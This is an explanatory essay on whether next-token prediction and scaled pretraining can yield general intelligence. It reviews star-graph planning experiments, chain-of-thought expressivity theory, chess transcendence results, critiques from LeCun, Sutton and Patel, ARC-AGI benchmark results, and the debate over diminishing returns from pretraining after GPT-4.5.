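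Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs: a small transformer from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They tested each network on new graphs of the same shape. All three did about as well as someone choosing a path at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks followed that path outwards more than 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with 20 paths. GPT-2 Large gave these results:

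| Graph | Random choice of path | Ordinary training | Whole path at once | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The last column still uses teacher forcing, but the model writes the path backwards from the goal, so every step is a lookup. Its success confirms that the network can learn the necessary operations. In the "whole path at once" column, dummy tokens replace the revealed part of the answer, so the model has to predict all the nodes from the graph alone. This removes the cheat, and GPT-2 Large then usually learned to find the path. However, the small transformer learned this way only on the simplest graph, and Mamba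 never did. DeepSeek's models predict just one extra token in pretraining, which is a much weaker remedy than predicting a whole answer.

Other researchers have reproduced the failure and narrowed its cause. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that ordinary next-token training did poorly on four further star graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) showed that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in other settings, and that the problem lies partly in how the task represents the graph. For instance, training on the same graph with several different goals improved the results.

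It is much less certain that this failure affects models trained on natural text. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider it unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation, and they did not test very large models. They conjecture that fiction might have the same structure. In their example, the hero's friend turns against him and later turns out to have been a double agent. The author had to plan the explanation before writing the betrayal, but a model that has the betrayal in its context can predict the explanation without learning to plan ahead.

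Models may learn to plan ahead more easily from ordinary text than from star graphs. Star graphs of one fixed size offer no easier version of the problem, whereas text requires lookahead over many distances, starting with the choice between "a" and "an". Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that short paths are learnable and that earlier training on related tasks can make the decisive step easier. Learning short-range planning could therefore help a model learn longer-range planning, though their experiments don't test this. Wyatt and colleagues, who criticize next-token prediction, describe a study of GPT-J-6B in which a single internal state was enough to predict two or three tokens ahead. GPT-J is a base model, so this ability can't have come from post-training, as it might have in the rhyming experiment on Claude. The study doesn't show that a model can plan over much longer spans, such as the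 plot of a novel.

### What a model can compute in one pass

A limit on what the network can compute is different from a failure to learn. A transformer runs through a fixed number of layers once for each token it writes. A longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations the transformer can do in sequence before writing each token stays the same.

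Theorists use circuits to describe what transformers can compute. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that circuits suit transformers because both do a lot of work in parallel in a few stages. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve when their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs.

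Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps almost certainly lies outside TC⁰. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous ones, and nobody knows a way to collapse the series into a fixed number of parallel stages. The result depends on a conjecture in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved. If it is true, any fixed model would fail at some length, though a given model may well handle twenty swaps and a deeper one may handle more. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) finds a similar barrier for arithmetic expressions and systems of equations, where answering without writing out intermediate steps would require a prohibitively large network.

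If the model writes intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, each written token becomes input to the next pass. The text then serves as memory, and the total number of sequential operations grows with its length. The model can write down the arrangement of the cups after each swap, which reduces the problem to a series of easy ones. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds for an input of length n:

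| Number of written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can compute, such as the positions of the cups |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way connections |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

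The proofs of what written steps make possible assume a slightly idealised transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result by another method. It shows that a constant-depth transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In practice, a polynomial number of steps may still be far too many. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves doubt that so many passes through a large model would be feasible, and a real context window has a maximum length.

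Training is also not guaranteed to find every function a model can compute. A transformer with constant depth can compute parity in a single pass, but parity is the standard example of a function that is hard to learn from answers alone.

Malach (2023) proves in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. A linear predictor that must answer in a single step can't even compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. It can learn more complex functions here because the dataset contains every intermediate step of the calculation, so the model only has to learn one easy transition at a time. In one experiment, a 775-million-parameter network without attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information across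 positions, learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples. It did about as well as a 7-billion-parameter transformer that other researchers had trained for arithmetic.

This defence of next-token prediction is strong, but it holds only if someone supplies the intermediate steps. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens needed to learn a task its "length complexity". In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) also treat learning from visible steps and learning from questions and answers alone as separate problems. They find that when the same rule generates every step, the number of examples needed does not have to grow with the length of the chain.

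The star graph fits this account because its answer depends on a calculation that runs backwards from the goal, and the training data never includes that calculation before the first node. Much human writing also leaves out the working behind its answers. Textbooks often include it, but the transcript of the physics professor's interview does not. More text of that kind would not give the model the missing steps, though the model might still learn to work some of them out in order to predict the text better.

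### Surpassing the people who wrote the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test the ceiling that Patel had suggested to Sutskever. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games played online at Lichess, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. Each model learned only from games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then estimated each model's rating by having it play the chess program Stockfish.

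The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not get past its cap.

The improvement depends on how a program picks moves from the model's probabilities. Suppose that in some position, players find the best move 40% of the time, and their mistakes are spread over many other moves, each played at most 10% of the time. If the model has learned these frequencies and the program samples moves in proportion to them, it plays the best move 40% of the time, like the players. If the program always takes the most likely move, which is in effect a vote among the players, it plays the best move every time. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At 1, the program samples in proportion to the probabilities, and near 0, it almost always takes the most likely move.

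Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, where every expert is equally likely to answer every question, a model at temperature 1 can never beat the best expert. In the experiment, the high ratings appeared at a temperature of 0.001. Compared with temperature 1, this raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This pattern fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders.

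Voting helps only if people make different mistakes. If most players make the same mistake, it becomes the most likely move, and a low temperature makes the model choose it more often. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the 1500 model failed to improve. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, and suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. They also warn that their result isn't evidence of novel abstract reasoning, since the model only removes errors.

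A model can also outperform the individual people it learns from in other ways. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on the writings of simulated experts about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts but made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A model can also benefit if people write mostly about what they know, because lawyers' views on a legal question, for example, will then outweigh everyone else's. This helps even when non-lawyers share a misconception that would win a simple vote of the whole population.

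The most interesting case for general capability is when a model combines facts from different people. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a model that has learned both facts may answer a question that neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when the two facts fit into a common structure that is simpler to learn than a list of all the answers. Such an answer can be new to everyone, so learning by imitation does not strictly limit a model to what any person knows. The model still needs sources that contain the separate facts, and it must learn to combine them, which the orbit experiments suggest does not happen automatically.

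A model trained on text that records outcomes, like the doctors' case histories, is not limited to the writers' judgement either. The limit is strongest where the text records only people's choices, as a list of chess moves largely does. Even there, it comes from imitating people rather than from using neural networks. AlphaZero, which learned chess by RL, played far better than the best conventional programs of its time, although RL was not the only reason, since it also searched ahead during play.

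### Objective, architecture and missing steps

Only the limit on a single pass comes from the architecture. It would apply to the same transformer under any training objective, and RL does not add layers. Chain of thought removes this limit in principle, but makes outputs longer.

The star-graph failure comes from the objective combined with the order of the answer, since the same networks succeed when they write the path backwards. With RL, the model would no longer be shown the correct earlier steps during training, because it has to continue from its own tokens. That might not be enough, because if the model answers directly and is scored only on the whole path, it still learns almost nothing except whether its first step was right, which is the same uninformative signal as before. RL would help much more if the model sometimes traced the path backwards before answering, because the reward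 could then make it do so more often.

Errors compound during generation, and teacher forcing can make this worse. Because it trains the model only on correct prefixes, the model gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, a problem known as exposure bias. In RL, the model's attempts include its own mistakes, so training can reward the attempts that recover from them. RL also need not rely on imitation, because it can score a result without comparing it to what a person would have done, provided something other than human opinion can check the result.

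So none of the four arguments rules out the route claim. They are stronger against the sufficiency claim, because pretraining alone is enough only if people have written down enough of the intermediate steps or the model can infer them from finished text. Scale makes that inference more plausible, but no theorem guarantees it.

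## Does a model trained on text lack something that general intelligence needs?

A model could overcome every limit of the next-token objective and still fall short if text leaves out something that people need to become intelligent. Yann LeCun thinks it leaves out the physical world. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that language models copy people instead of finding out what their own actions lead to. Dwarkesh Patel makes the more practical complaint that a model doesn't get better at a job by doing it. If they are right, language models should struggle with tasks unlike anything in their training data. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to check whether they do.

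### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun often compares the text a language model trains on with what a small child sees. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, he puts the text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is nearly everything publicly available online. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second. That gives

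Text: 20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

Sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

Both totals are close to the 100 terabytes LeCun claims. The Decoder's account of his debate with Adam Brown gives the rate as 20 megabytes a second, but that would make the child's total ten times larger than the one it reports, so he probably meant 2 megabytes a second.

LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In the calculation behind this claim, the child and the chatbot receive roughly the same number of bytes, so it supports the claim only if a byte of sight teaches more than a byte of text.

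A byte of text seems likely to carry more information than a byte of sight, because each moment of sight is nearly the same as the one before. By LeCun's count, a child who looks at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much data as 2.4 billion tokens of text, or around 20,000 books. He could answer that repetition is useful, since a learner needs regularities to predict what it will see next. That may be a good reason to learn from video, but it makes the number of bytes largely irrelevant.

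People born blind receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and still become generally intelligent, which refutes the argument from quantity. Blind children do touch things, hear them and move around among them, so a mind may still need some contact with the world. But touch and hearing carry much less data than sight, so a fairly small amount of contact may be enough.

Developers can also train language models on images and video, but LeCun objects that next-token prediction works badly there. A model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. He says that attempts to learn about the world by predicting pixels have failed for 20 years. Video generators have improved a lot, though it is still doubtful that they model physics accurately. Google's Genie 3 produces photorealistic scenes that a software agent can move around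 in, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

At least one of LeCun's predictions about text has failed. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that pushing a table moves the objects on it, so a language model would never learn this, however powerful it was. By the following year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Other evidence is more favourable to him. A transformer learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its implied map of the city contained nonsensical routes. The experiment with planetary orbits had a similar result.

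LeCun also points out that no robot can clear the dinner table. That may reflect the limits of robotics more than a lack of general capability, which concerns cognitive work. An engineer who lost the use of her hands would still be an engineer. His argument matters here only if a poor understanding of physical cause and effect also makes a model worse at cognitive work.

### What AMI Labs has shown

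LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to build an alternative. His company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), is developing world models, which predict how a situation will change, usually in response to an action. Its *Official launch* (2026) announced a $1.03 billion funding round.

LeCun's preferred design is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, z. A predictor, F, takes that list and an action, a, and predicts the list for the next image. In simplified form, the training loss is

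L = ‖F(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λR

The first term, the prediction error, would on its own allow a useless solution in which the encoder encodes every image as the same numbers and the predictor is always right. The term R prevents this by penalising encodings that don't spread out, and λ sets its weight. Since the model never has to reproduce the image, the encoder can drop unpredictable details. To plan, a program searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the encoding of a goal image.

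This makes planning much faster. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), *V-JEPA 2*, from LeCun's former group at Meta, plans a robot's action in about 16 seconds, while a method that generates pixels takes about four minutes. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a world model with 15 million parameters that plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, with competitive results.

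The most informative results from AMI's own researchers come from *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which stacks several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top level plans a rough route, and the levels below it fill in the movements. In a simulated maze, this raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18% with one level to 73% with three. The higher levels kept track of the robot's position but lost the details of its legs, as LeCun's theory predicts. Three levels did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. The researchers also applied the method to video of real robots, but they only compared plans offline and no robot carried them out.

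These experiments support the idea that abstract prediction helps with planning movement, but they don't compare JEPA with a language model on anything a language model is good at. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*, Cadot (2026) describes a more direct comparison that LeCun and Randall Balestriero have since claimed. They say a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. Even if this holds up, it wouldn't necessarily make the small model better at law or programming.

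FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* reports that AMI had released no public model or product by August 2026. Its forecaster, who acknowledges believing in language models, gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models complementary to language models. His position is much milder than LeCun's, and it is compatible with the route claim if language models can do most cognitive work without world models.

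### Learning from consequences

In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what will happen. In his view, predicting the next word isn't a real goal because the prediction doesn't change the world. Since the model doesn't act, it can't learn whether a different action would have worked better.

This is accurate about pretraining, except that text also records what happened, so a model that predicts the bat farmer's fever is predicting an event as well as a doctor's words. But the model learns from other people's experiments and can't run its own, so it can't choose to examine the farmer and see what it finds.

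David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning (RL), and Sutton set out the alternative in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect agents to learn mostly from their own interaction with the world. RL on tasks already provides some of the four features they describe for such agents.

| What Silver and Sutton describe | What agentic training provides |
|---|---|
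| One long stream of experience, in which an agent adapts over months or years | Separate attempts, usually with a fresh start each time, and weights that stay fixed after release |
| Actions and observations in an environment, beyond conversation with people | Yes, though mostly in software, where the model runs programs and reads the results |
| Rewards that come from the consequences of actions | Partly: a test suite measures a real result, but developers choose the tasks and write the tests |
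| Planning that need not follow human ways of thinking | Partly: the model starts with human reasoning, and RL can then change it |

A model that edits a program, sees a test fail and tries something else is learning from consequences if the final score changes its weights. Sutton's objection therefore applies mainly to the sufficiency claim. The remaining objections to the route claim are that the consequences are narrow and that the learning stops. Transformer notes that animals work things out in situations with no clear right answer, where it is hard to tell which action earned a reward, and that models still do poorly in such situations.

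Silver wants to do without human data. He raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 for a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that has no product yet. His best precedent is AlphaZero, which learned board games from scratch. But AlphaZero had exact rules, a simulator that needed little compute, and a clear result. In Go, even two players who move at random will produce a winner, so a model can learn from the first game. A network with random weights that tried to repair a piece of software would practically never pass the tests, so RL would have no success to reinforce. Imitating people gets a model to the point where some of its attempts succeed. So for most useful tasks, pretraining looks more like a precondition for learning from experience than an alternative to it.

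### Fifty hours of lessons

Another version of the complaint is that AI systems need far more experience than people to learn a skill, which researchers call low sample efficiency. A writer in Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida licence. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the road miles alone take 8 million hours, which is 160,000 times the writer's 50.

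The comparison is unfair in several ways. The Waymo system isn't a language model, and passing a driving test is easier than running a fleet of taxis without drivers. The teenager had also spent sixteen years learning to see, move and cross the road. But a sixteen-year-old has been awake for fewer than 100,000 hours, so even if all of them counted as practice, Waymo would have needed at least 80 times as much.

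Evolution probably explains some of the difference. Newborns only minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes, far too little to store a large amount of experience. Much of what evolution supplied may therefore be a better way of learning. If so, the critics have identified a real advantage people have over neural networks.

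The advantage may not be decisive. A developer pays for pretraining once and can then run any number of copies. If the finished model learns new tasks quickly, inefficient training makes it more expensive but doesn't limit what it can do. Neural networks also don't always need enormous datasets. CompressARC, which won third place in a 2025 contest for research papers, trains a network on one ARC puzzle at a time, with no pretraining or outside data. It solves between 20% and 34% of the original puzzles, according to ARC Prize, which runs the contest.

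### Learning on the job

Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving through work, is the main obstacle to replacing people with language models. A new employee is often of little use at first and becomes valuable by absorbing context and noticing mistakes, but a language model's weights don't change as it works. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next beginner, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the instructions were.

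One reply is that a model can learn without changing its weights. It can use anything in its context, the text it is currently processing, and a million-token context holds several long books. When the context fills up, software can summarise it or save notes to a file. If experience in a job consists mostly of facts and procedures, such as which client wants which format, good notes might be enough. Patel's example of playing the saxophone suits his argument especially well because people can't fully write that skill down.

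OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much stored context can affect a model's performance. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead. On the public games, the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model could learn a good deal during a game when the software preserved its context.

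Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks such methods can't go far enough. He argues that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitating people who learn. Long-term learning changes the learner through millions of small steps, and the only practical way to find out where they lead is to run them and update the weights. A model with fixed weights would have to predict the outcome of a process it isn't carrying out. He also expects language models to fail when they have to work with many interrelated new concepts that exist only in the context. If he is right, a group of models sealed off for the equivalent of a century could not develop a new science, however many notes they took.

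The argument is most convincing for long stretches of learning in which each new idea depends on the last. It is weaker for ordinary jobs, which rarely require anyone to invent a field. It also doesn't rule out retraining a model on its own experience by updating its weights. Developers already do this between releases, but these updates are months apart and combine everyone's data, and they may leave out what a model learned in one particular office. Byrnes doubts that models could teach themselves new concepts by training on their own output, but there is little evidence about this yet. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent that carries updated weights from game to game and scored 63.1% on the public games in May 2026, but the developer reported that score himself and ARC Prize did not verify it.

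### Puzzles and games that nobody has seen

Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, such as "every shape falls until it hits something", and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't recall the answer. People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and between them solved every one. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format with longer chains of rules, and takes people about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds.

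ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, a handful of possible actions and no instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI used (a) compared with a typical successful human (h):

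S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where a person took ten gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, private puzzles | Winner of the 2020 contest, a brute-force search | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1, private puzzles | Best entry in the 2024 contest | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the 2025 contest | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3, official leaderboard | Claude Opus 4.6, best score at launch, March 2026 | 0.50% |
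| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 99.9% |

The contest entries ran under tight limits on computing power, so their scores don't show what the largest models of those years could do.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, much as OpenAI did for Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because they come from different harnesses. The fair comparison, between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's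 62.7%, still shows a very large gain in a few months.

The title of that article goes too far, though. Neither harness gives the model any information about the games. Some other harnesses do. Researchers at Duke tailored one to a few public games, and with it Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter gives Astra better access to its own earlier thinking, which human players normally have. The 99.9% is therefore a reasonable measure of what Astra can do with a working memory, and the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

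The result counts against several sceptical predictions. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels. As recently as July 2026, ARC Prize described the games as easy for humans and hard for AI. It had also argued in its launch paper that a model's reasoning, unlike a human's, is bound to the subjects it knows. The private games use no language or specialist knowledge and were deliberately made different from the public ones, so Astra's success is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim.

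A weaker version of the objection still holds, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra practised on. The foundation found signs of such practice with the older puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that the number 3 meant green, which is correct in ARC's colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions until few new puzzles are unfamiliar to it. Keeping the games private makes this harder, but a score alone can't rule it out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports similar doubts among researchers about how much the test shows.

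In March 2026, the foundation reported that the latest base models still did poorly even on the original puzzles unless they could reason before answering. This is evidence against the sufficiency claim, though the paper gives no scores for these models, and some of the difficulty may come from having to answer in a single pass.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals. The games are also short, and human testers finished about nine in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. Astra has therefore shown that a language model with further training can learn something new as efficiently as a person over ten minutes, at least in games like these. Patel and Byrnes are talking about learning that takes months, so to test their objection, someone would have to give a model a job for that long and measure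 how much it improved.

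## Has scaling up pretraining stopped paying?

Developers will stop scaling up pretraining when the improvement from a larger run no longer justifies its cost, whatever pretraining could achieve in principle. By early 2025, many people thought that point had come. Their main evidence was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about ten times the computing power, or compute, of GPT-4 and withdrew within months.

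### From GPT-1 to GPT-4.5

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before. Three such increases from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiply to about 1,000,000, which matches the factor that the philosopher Toby Ord gives in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

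On this scale, a tenfold increase is half a step, hence the name GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster of machines had enough capacity to train the model, so the company had to spread the training over several.

OpenAI released GPT‑4.5 in February 2025. Unlike the company's reasoning models, it did not write a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, an earlier model that also answered directly, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

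| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It did much worse than o3-mini in mathematics and software repair, but scored far higher on factual knowledge and completed three times as many of the freelance jobs. So whether the larger pretraining run seemed worthwhile depended a good deal on the test. These scores don't isolate the effect of ten times the compute, because GPT-4o was already an improvement on GPT-4 and OpenAI had also changed the post-training.

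GPT-4.5's price made its gains harder to defend. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that developers paid $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output. According to Lockwood, that was 15 times GPT-4o's price for input and 10 times its price for output. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "giant" and "expensive" in a post that Quartz quotes. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that pretraining had begun to yield diminishing returns. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI said at launch that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers, and by October Ord described it as "quietly retired".

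### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Transformer calculated that another hundredfold step would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI inferred that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI has not published a figure for either model.

Epoch AI explains that most models used to receive about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new ways of training models to reason, which made additional post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If the developer spends the same $2 million on the new methods, it can match that model with $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold figure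 is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have made a still better model by applying the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. In RL, a model has to make many attempts, and each one takes longer and costs more when the model is larger. Researchers also need suitable tasks and many experiments to find which settings work. Anthropic was ahead in coding, so OpenAI probably chose to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

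GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included. Media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The smaller final run therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI had lost interest in compute.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcast host.) They also claim that OpenAI had "pretraining problems", which it had fixed by January 2026. If they are right, part of the apparent slowdown in pretraining came from engineering problems at one company.

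### What each explanation predicts

People who say that pretraining has "hit a wall" may be making any of three claims, each with different consequences: that each improvement costs more than the last, that further scaling no longer improves models, or that the money would bring larger gains elsewhere.

| Explanation | How a model with ten times the pretraining compute should perform | What developers should do next |
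|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | As the trend in earlier models predicts | Keep scaling while the gain is worth the rising price |
| A hard limit | Worse than the trend predicts, because something such as new text has run out | Stop, or find a substitute for what has run out |
| A better alternative | As the trend predicts | Spend on the alternative first, then return to pretraining when its cheap gains are gone |

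Diminishing returns alone can't explain the timing of the slowdown, because they were there from the start. Under the scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss only slightly. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, says in *OpenAI’s former Head of Research, Bob McGrew* that diminishing returns are "baked in", because a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of its training compute. Each equal improvement therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor. This was also true between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when OpenAI kept scaling.

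The evidence on GPT-4.5 mostly counts against a hard limit at that scale. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the company was "seeing the same returns" as before and that the model performed as OpenAI had projected. Chen had an obvious interest in saying so, but an outside analysis had a similar result. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimated how scores rise with compute from eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of each other, so its methods probably changed little and the differences between the models should mostly reflect compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. The comparison assumes that OpenAI's models gain from compute at the same rate as Meta's, which may not be true.

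The cheaper gains available from RL explain more of the shift away from scaling pretraining. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on the RL stage instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI quotes the remark in an earlier analysis of reasoning models. Scaling up pretraining tenfold cost hundreds of times more than that. A developer with a fixed budget and impatient customers would have chosen RL even if pretraining worked as well as ever.

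Scaling up post-training takes little compute only while post-training is much smaller than pretraining. Suppose a developer starts by spending 1% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, and increases it tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites. After eight months the two are equal, and another tenfold increase in post-training takes as much additional compute as a tenfold increase in pretraining. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

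McGrew gives another reason for a pause. A pretraining run occupies an entire data centre for months, so a much larger run has to wait for a larger one, which takes years to build. Developers can improve reasoning training in the meantime. On this account, pretraining should advance in jumps, with long gaps that look like stagnation.

### How much text is left

The best argument for a hard limit is that developers will run out of text. Sutskever made this argument in a December 2024 talk, and he later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that 2020 to 2025 had been "the age of scaling". The usual estimate comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they put the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032.

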